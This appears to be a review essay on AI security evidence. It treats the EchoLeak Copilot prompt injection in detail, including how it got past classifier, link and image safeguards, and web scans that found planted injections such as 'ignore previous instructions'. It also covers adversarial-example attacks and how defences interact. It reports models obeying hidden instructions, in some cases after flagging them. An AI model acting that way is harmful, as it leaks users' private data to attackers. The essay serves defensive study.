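One of the best documented cases is EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Copilot answers questions using an employee's emails and files. Researchers at Aim Security found that an outsider could steal confidential information by emailing the employee hidden instructions. The employee didn't have to open the email or click anything. When Copilot later retrieved the email while answering a question, it could follow the instructions and put confidential information into a web address, which the employee's software then contacted automatically.

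Copilot had several safeguards against this kind of attack. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, trace how each one failed:

| Safeguard | Purpose | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Injection classifier | Detect instructions aimed at Copilot in incoming text | Missed a message that read like ordinary business |
| Link filter | Remove outside links from Copilot's answers | Recognised only some ways of writing a link |
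| Image restrictions | Load images only from approved addresses | An approved Microsoft service could pass requests on to other addresses |

Only the first of these is a learned model. The other two failed because of web security faults that could have occurred in software without any AI. If the image restrictions alone had held, the attacker would have needed just one click from the employee.

Copilot lacked a more basic safeguard. It put text from outside senders together with the company's internal documents and had no reliable way to stop that text from controlling what happened to the documents.

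Aim Security reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, so customers had nothing to install, and both companies published the details in June. According to Reddy and Gujral, Copilot now removes certain links and images from incoming outside content, and Microsoft reportedly added options to keep outside messages away from Copilot in some situations. Keeping those messages out restores a boundary between Copilot and outside content, but Copilot may then miss useful information.

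Reddy and Gujral also recommend marking outside text to keep the model from obeying it. This would probably help against simple attacks, but it closely resembles Spotlighting, which Nasr and colleagues' search overcame 99% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Limiting what Copilot can send out doesn't depend on the model recognising an attack.

Microsoft said it had no evidence that anyone had used EchoLeak against customers, so the case is a researchers' demonstration on a real product. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* records that Microsoft rated EchoLeak's severity 9.3 on a standard scale from 0 to 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5.

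The publicity around EchoLeak overstated its novelty. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a similar flaw in the same product, which a researcher found in February 2024 and Microsoft fixed that July. The earlier attack required the user to click a link.

### What the system is allowed to do

The developer Simon Willison had already seen similar data thefts demonstrated on a dozen products. He attributes them to a "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. Copilot had all three. His explanation concerns a system's permissions. If it is right, removing any one of the three would prevent the theft even if the model remained just as easy to fool.

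Meta's "rule of two" advises that an agent should have at most two of the three properties in any session that doesn't require human approval. In *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026), Ariel Fogel of Pillar Security warns that the rule limits the damage but isn't a complete defence, because researchers have shown attacks that work with only two of the properties. For instance, an agent that reads untrusted text and can delete files can do harm without sending anything out.

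Fogel also mentions attacks in which a list of approved commands helped the attacker, because the agent already had permission to run everything the attack required. EchoLeak similarly relied on an approved Microsoft service. An operator who approves an address or command therefore has to consider everything an attacker could do with it.

Nobody has varied these permissions one at a time across many deployed systems. The evidence that they matter comes from tracing how individual attacks worked. For EchoLeak this evidence is fairly convincing, since without access to private data there would have been nothing to steal. But tracing individual attacks doesn't show how many attacks on other systems a given restriction would stop.

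### Prompt injection on the open web

Two studies from 2026 looked for prompt injections that people had placed on websites. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses from October 2025 for nearly 4,000 telltale phrases, such as "ignore previous instructions". They found 27,860 matches, but many were in tutorials or articles about prompt injection. They checked the matches by hand and confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about 8 pages per million addresses searched. The pages belonged to only 285 of the 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites) in the search.

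They found another 3,312 injections with two search engines for internet-connected machines. These are the purposes of all 15,387, some of which had more than one:

| Purpose | Injections | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt AI systems, mostly by making them produce nonsense | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Stop AI systems from reusing personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Find out whether a visitor is an AI | 3,096 | 245 |
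| Override earlier instructions, with no clear purpose | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote a product, website or job applicant | 1,521 | 139 |
| Steal data | 13 | 10 |

In the web search, four fifths of the injections came from site owners. Many of them wanted to keep AI companies from collecting their content, whereas most threat models assume the attacker is a thief. Nine of the 13 attempts at theft were only requests for the AI system's own instructions.

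Khodayari and colleagues then asked 13 models to summarise pages containing 100 different injections, with each page in four formats. The models followed the injection in about 1.6% of the 5,200 trials. The highest rate was 8%, for small models that received a page as plain text. Plain text removes clues such as whether the instruction was in an invisible part of the page. The rates for other formats were lower partly because some pages were too long for the models, which then failed to do the task. In six cases, a model pointed out the injection but still followed it.

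Google ran a similar search in 2026 and mostly found pranks, attempts to influence search results, and messages telling AI systems to stay away. It also found a few crude attempts to steal data or delete a user's files, and hardly any used the more advanced methods that researchers had published in 2025. The number of malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google didn't publish the counts, so the rise could represent very few pages.

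Google attributes the lack of serious attacks to the past difficulty of prompt injection and to the fact that a compromised assistant often couldn't carry out the attacker's instructions reliably. As agents become more capable and attackers automate their work, Google expects more and better attacks. This is a forecast, but it agrees with Apruzzese and colleagues' view that attackers prefer whatever takes the fewest resources.

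Both searches looked for well-known phrases, so they probably understate attackers' skill. The EchoLeak email avoided such phrases to get past Microsoft's classifier, so a similar search would probably have missed it even if it had been on a web page. Neither study covered private email or most social media, and a website can show an injection only to AI agents and a harmless page to everyone else.

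### What practitioners worry about

Some researchers survey people who might have seen attacks. For *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives*, Kumar and colleagues (2020) interviewed 28 organisations. Of these, 18 had more than 1,000 employees, and 22 were in security-sensitive fields such as finance and health care. Most lacked the tools to protect their machine learning systems or respond to an attack. The sample included no start-ups, and Kumar and colleagues warned that it might not represent industry as a whole.

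*Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse et al., 2022) surveyed 139 practitioners and found that organisations had more defences if they had already faced threats or expected to become a target. *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023) surveyed 271 practitioners and compared the attacks that researchers study with the way companies use AI. All of the attacks were possible in practice, but researchers often assumed the attacker had information that real attackers would seldom have. Both surveys mainly cover older kinds of AI system, and practitioners can report only attacks that somebody noticed.

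The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit organisation, provides more recent evidence of opinion by ranking the main security risks of applications built on language models. The OWASP (2026) list, published in August, puts prompt injection first, as both earlier editions did. But Coker (2026), in *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, reports that it would not have made the top ten if OWASP had ranked the risks by incidents alone.

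This is possible because practitioners' votes made up about 75% of the ranking and incidents only 25%, according to Cyber Security News. OWASP had collected 7,714 incidents, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. OWASP's definition of prompt injection is also broad enough to cover input from the user, so it includes many attacks that others would call jailbreaks.

OWASP says few successful attacks become public because companies work hard to stop prompt injection. That may be true, but the count would also be low if few criminals had tried, or if victims had recorded the resulting theft as a data leak without finding the cause. Practitioners may also worry about prompt injection because researchers have demonstrated it so often. The votes and the incidents agreed closely for the second risk on the list, the disclosure of sensitive information.

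"Excessive agency", meaning that a system has more tools, permissions or independence than it needs, rose from sixth place to third. OWASP advises developers to assume that an injection will eventually succeed and to limit what the model can do when that happens.

### Why incident counts give no success rate

An attack success rate requires the number of attempts, which incident databases don't have. Suppose that attackers make $N$ attempts, a share $a$ of them succeed, and somebody notices and reports a share $q$ of the successes. The expected number of reported incidents is then

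$$R = N \times a \times q$$

If one success in ten becomes public, ten reported incidents could come from 1,000 attempts with a success rate of 10%, or from 100,000 attempts with a rate of 0.1%. The count alone doesn't show whether a system is weak but rarely attacked or strong but often attacked. Similarly, a rise in reported incidents may only mean that reporting has improved.

People could be noticing only a very small share of attacks. ShadowLeak, a flaw that researchers reported to OpenAI in June 2025, let an attacker steal data through ChatGPT's research agent by sending an email. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* points out that the data left from the agent's side of the service, so the theft might leave no trace in the user's browser or the employer's monitoring software. A company that discovers a theft may also prefer not to disclose it.

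Combining the web searches with laboratory tests doesn't solve this. The searches count injections on pages, but not how many agents read each page or what those agents were allowed to do. The 1.6% from Khodayari and colleagues' tests is for models that only had to write a summary.

The operator of a system is in a better position, because it can record every input and have people inspect a random sample, including inputs that raised no alarm. The sample would have to be large. If attacks were as rare among inputs as injections were among the pages in Khodayari and colleagues' web search, a random sample of 100,000 inputs would contain fewer than one attack on average.

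## What reviews of the published studies show

Published experiments usually include failed attacks, unlike most incident reports, so reviewers can collect success rates from many papers and look for patterns. This takes far less work than running new experiments. However, the papers use different models, attack budgets and methods, and any of these differences could produce a pattern.

### Ranking attackers by what they know

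The NIST taxonomy puts every attacker between black-box and white-box into one grey-box class. *SoK: Analyzing Adversarial Examples* (Fenaux and Kerschbaum, 2024) proposes a finer ordering for attacks on image classifiers. It represents each piece of the attacker's knowledge as an oracle, an imaginary device that answers the attacker's questions. One oracle might give the model's scores for any image, and another the model's architecture. The oracles cover four subjects: the model, the data, the training procedure and any extra defences.

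One oracle ranks above another if an efficient program can work out the second oracle's answers from the first's, but not the reverse. Suppose that three people want to attack the same classifier:

- Alice can send it photographs and see the scores, such as 0.7 for cat, 0.2 for dog and 0.1 for truck. Ben can send photographs too, but sees only the answer, "cat". Alice can work out what Ben sees by picking the highest score. Ben can't work out the scores, because 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 would give the same answer. Alice therefore ranks above Ben.
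- Carla knows that the classifier is a ResNet-18, but can't send it anything. She can't work out Ben's answers, because they depend on the network's parameters. Ben can't be sure of the architecture, because different architectures can give the same answers. Neither ranks above the other.

Mathematicians call an ordering with such gaps a partial order. Someone who knows what both Ben and Carla know ranks above both of them, and someone who has the parameters ranks above everyone here.

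An attacker who ranks higher can in principle do at least as well as one who ranks lower, because they can ignore the extra knowledge. But the ranking doesn't show how much that knowledge helps, or whether Ben or Carla is more dangerous.

Fenaux and Kerschbaum define success through a game, as cryptographers do for ciphers:

1. The defender trains a classifier.
2. The attacker uses the available oracles to make an altered image.
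3. A "distinguisher" tries to tell whether the image is an attack. If it raises the alarm, the attacker loses.
4. Otherwise the classifier labels the image. The attacker wins if the label is wrong or, in a targeted attack, if it is the label the attacker wanted.

In most experiments the distinguisher is only a limit on the size of the perturbation, such as 8/255, but it could also be a person or a detector. The attacker may have a copy of the distinguisher to practise on, or only a rough idea of how it works.

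The share of games won includes images that the classifier would have got wrong anyway. To correct for this, Fenaux and Kerschbaum propose the score $a^2 - b^2$, where $a$ is the error rate under attack and $b$ is the error rate without one. For example, five defended ImageNet classifiers had an average error rate of 68.5% under one attack and 39.3% without it, so the attack's score is only about 0.31. But because the rates are squared, the same 40-point increase oddly scores higher on a worse classifier. An increase from 10% to 50% scores 0.24, while one from 50% to 90% scores 0.56. Publishing both error rates would be clearer.

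### Which knowledge went with success

Fenaux and Kerschbaum gathered 83 papers, mostly from 2022 onwards, and narrowed them to 20. They then compared the published results of untargeted attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. These are the error rates for undefended classifiers, in per cent:

| What the attacker had | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 96–100 | 100 |
| Scores, through queries | 98.5 | 100 |
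| Labels, through queries | 99.5 | – |
| Training data and details of the training, but no access to the model | 19–93 | 93 |
| Other data and details of the training, but no access to the model | – | 47 |

Attacks had the highest success rates when the attacker knew the model itself, but seeing only the labels it output was enough to make an undefended classifier useless. Attackers with no access to the model had to rely on transfer, and for them the training data seemed to matter most. Fenaux and Kerschbaum also noticed that most transfer attacks used the defender's training procedure to build a substitute model, although the papers rarely listed that procedure as something the attacker had to know.

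These comparisons are weak evidence about causes. The 47% comes from one attack on one custom-built network, so it could be due to the attack or the network rather than the data. Three of the ImageNet transfer attacks relied on the same knowledge, but their error rates ranged from 72% to 93%. One could change every colour value by about 4%, another could completely change 1,024 pixels, and the paper on the third didn't state its limit. Some papers also left out accuracy on clean images, so Fenaux and Kerschbaum used figures from other papers.

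The quality of the attack can matter as much as the attacker's knowledge. Two attacks on the same adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network had error rates of 21% and 47%, although both used the network's parameters and data similar to its training data. The more successful attack also used the training loss, but Fenaux and Kerschbaum doubt that this explains the gap.

The reviewers conclude that transfer attacks may be easier than researchers had thought, even against defended classifiers. On CIFAR-10, they give average error rates of 47.5% for a transfer attack and about 42% for the two best white-box attacks. But the five transfer results average 42.5%, and they come from different networks. Four of the five networks used ensemble adversarial training, which trains a network on attacks made for other networks. The fifth used Mądry and colleagues' method, and its error rate was 21.6% under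 the transfer attack and 12.9% without any attack.

Selective publication makes the effect of attackers' knowledge even harder to see. If researchers published only attacks that succeed more than 90% of the time, the average success rate would be above 90% at every level of knowledge, whether or not knowledge helped. Attackers with little knowledge might have to try many ideas before one worked, but the failures would be missing from the literature.

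### Black-box attacks against stronger baselines

Running the methods again under common conditions removes some of these differences, as Abad and colleagues did for 16 defences in their review of 183 backdoor papers. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK: Pitfalls in Evaluating Black-Box Attacks*, did the same for a few of the 164 attacks on image classifiers that they reviewed. They sorted the attacks by four assumptions about the attacker:

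- Query access: whether the attacker can query the target before the final attempt.
- Feedback: whether the target returns only a label, the scores of a few top classes, or all the scores.
- Quality of data: how closely the attacker's own data resembles the target's training data.
- Quantity of data: whether the attacker has enough data to train a useful substitute.

Most attacks used one of a few combinations of assumptions, and some realistic combinations had almost no attacks. Only one attack was designed for a target that returns the top few scores, although many commercial services do this. No attack assumed that the attacker had plenty of data that differed from the target's training data, even though anyone can download large collections of photographs and companies often keep their training data secret.

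Suya and colleagues tried to fill the first gap by adapting Square Attack to use only the top class's score. The new version easily beat the one existing attack for this setting, but mostly did worse than an attack that sees only the label. Fenaux and Kerschbaum rank an attacker who sees the score above one who sees only the label, and the higher-ranked attacker could ignore the score and use the label-only attack. The result therefore shows that researchers haven't yet found a good way to use the score, not that the score is useless. Pooled success rates have the same limitation, since they depend on which ideas researchers have tried.

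Some claims of progress also disappeared when the attacks being compared had the same resources. An attack called ODS-RGF used four substitute models and needed an average of 1,242 queries, compared with 2,317 for Square Attack, which used no substitutes. Suya and colleagues gave Square Attack the same four models. They first attacked the substitutes, then ran Square Attack only on the images that failed to transfer. This combination made better use of the substitutes than ODS-RGF did. It needed an average of 117 queries and always succeeded, while ODS-RGF succeeded 97.7% of the time.

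Comparisons of transfer attacks usually give each attack the same number of steps, although some attacks take much longer per step than others. In one test, an attack called MIDI-FGSM did slightly worse than SMI-FGSM after 100 steps each, but it was nearly twice as fast and did better when both had 30 minutes per batch of images. Its success rate rose from below 20% to nearly 80% when it ran for long enough. A transfer attacker runs these steps on their own computer, so a limit on time makes more sense than a limit on steps.

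It is harder to know when to stop an attack, and Suya and colleagues found no local measurement that reliably showed the best time. The attacks fooled the substitute models almost immediately, but their success against the target kept rising long afterwards, so stopping at the first local success would miss much of that gain. Against one adversarially trained target, however, success peaked after about ten steps.

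### Side effects of a defence

A company usually needs protection against several kinds of attack, and a defence against one may help or hinder another. Duddu, Szyller and Asokan (2023), in *SoK: Unintended Interactions among Machine Learning Defenses and Risks*, reviewed studies of these side effects. They also include unfair treatment of different groups among the risks. Their survey contains several unwelcome combinations:

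- Adversarial training protects against evasion, but makes it easier to find out whether a record was in the training data.
- Differential privacy makes that harder, but can make evasion easier.
- Removing unusual training examples can stop poisoning. After retraining, though, the model memorises other records, which then become easier to identify.

Duddu and colleagues suggest that overfitting and memorisation are behind these effects. Overfitting means that a model does better on its training data than on new data. Memorisation concerns a single record, and they measure it as

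$$P(\text{correct label} \mid \text{record in training data}) - P(\text{correct label} \mid \text{record left out})$$

Here the "correct" label is the one in the dataset, even if it is a mistake. Suppose someone has labelled a photograph of a cat "truck". If models trained with this photograph call it a truck 90% of the time, and models trained without it do so 5% of the time, its memorisation is 0.85. A model behaves differently on records it has memorised, and an attacker can use this difference to work out which records the model was trained on. Adversarial training tends to increase the difference, while differential privacy reduces it.

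Duddu and colleagues predict side effects that nobody has studied by looking for factors that a defence and a risk share. If a defence reduces something that an attack relies on, it should also reduce the risk from that attack. For example, some attacks reconstruct people's data using differences in a model's outputs between groups. Fairness training makes those outputs more similar, so it should make reconstruction harder. They expected the benefit to be visible only when each record had few attributes, because records with many attributes are hard to reconstruct anyway.

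The test used census records and a model that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The attacker trained another network to reconstruct ten attributes of each person from the model's output. Fairness training raised the average reconstruction error from 0.85 to 0.95 over ten runs and lowered the model's accuracy from 84.4% to 78.0%. With 20 or 30 attributes, fairness training made no significant difference to reconstruction, as predicted.

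The experiment supports the prediction, but it didn't measure memorisation directly, so it is weaker evidence for the proposed cause. Duddu and colleagues acknowledge that their framework suggests correlation, not causation. In *Amulet*, Waheed, Duddu and Szyller (2025) provide software for testing such side effects and note that the field still lacks a comprehensive evaluation of the factors behind them.

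Two defences can also interfere with each other, which Duddu and colleagues' review didn't cover. *Landseer* (Sharma, Torres-Arias and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 35 published defences, checked whether their code worked and could be combined with other tools, and then brought 11 of them into a common test. How well the defences worked together depended on the stage at which each acted and on their order within a stage.

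Meng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses at Odds*, found similar effects in six language models. They applied two defences in sequence, each aimed at a different problem (harmful answers, leaks of training data or stereotypes). In 57 of 144 combinations, the second defence worked but weakened the first. In one test, they trained a small Llama model for safety and then applied a method that makes models forget private data. This method raised the share of harmful answers from 46.7% to 51.0% if the safety training had used pairs of better and worse answers, but lowered it from 29.5% to 25.9% if the model had instead been through adversarial training.

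The count of 57 includes any loss, however small. The losses ranged from 0.04% to about 80% of the first defence's benefit. Meng and colleagues ran each combination only once, so some of the smallest losses may be due to chance.

### More papers on attacks than on defences

Reviews also give evidence of what researchers choose to study. Zhang (2026), in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, classified the papers cited in 16 reviews of AI security and privacy, including those by Suya and colleagues and by Duddu and colleagues. Removing duplicates and papers that were mainly about neither attacks nor defences left 1,162 citations, of which 644 were to attack papers and 518 to defence papers, a ratio of 1.24 to 1.

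In the sample, security conferences and journals had 2.10 attack papers for each defence paper (189 to 90), and AI ones had 1.12 (332 to 297). Among the AI venues, four general conferences (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and AAAI) had more defence papers than attack papers, while three computer vision conferences had between 4.6 and 17 attack papers for each defence paper.

These figures depend heavily on which reviews are in the sample. Suya and colleagues' review of attacks cites 172 attack papers and 5 defence papers, while a review of certified defences cites 19 attack papers and 162 defence papers. Across all 16 reviews, counting duplicates, the ratio of attack papers to defence papers is 1.40. Leaving out Suya and colleagues' review lowers it to 1.10, and leaving out the one on certified defences raises it to 1.92. The tendency to cite more attack papers is more stable than the size of the ratio,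 since 12 of the 16 reviews do so (Zhang reports 11 in the text, but the table shows 12). Zhang also looked at 21 other surveys and found an average ratio of 2.15 in the 15 for which it could be calculated.

Zhang blames the incentives. An attack on one model under favourable conditions can be enough for a paper, and every new model is a new target. A defence has to withstand many attacks without making the system much worse, and an attack in a later paper may still break it. Defences can also require changes to hardware or large software systems, which are hard for a university team to make. These explanations are plausible, but the count doesn't test them.

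There are also reasons to publish more attack papers than defence papers. Researchers need to know how systems fail before they can protect them, and defences built too early may give false confidence. Attack research can also show that a threat is smaller than people believed. Zhang accepts this for new areas, but argues that researchers already understand older ones, such as adversarial examples, quite well. The gap between attack and defence papers widened between 2017 and 2022, but it should have narrowed as the field matured if attacks had dominated only because the field was young.

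That reply is weaker than it looks, because Zhang measures the gap as a number of papers. If a field doubles in size and the ratio stays the same, the gap doubles too. The gap's apparent narrowing after 2022 is probably not real, as Zhang says, because reviews take time to write and publish and so miss many recent papers.

The number of papers is also a poor measure of how much a field does for defence. Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen defences in one paper. Zhang's rules would probably count it as a single attack paper, although its main use is to help people test defences properly. One of the 16 reviews found no industry defences against several ways of copying a model, but companies have reasons to keep their protections secret and could be using unpublished ones.
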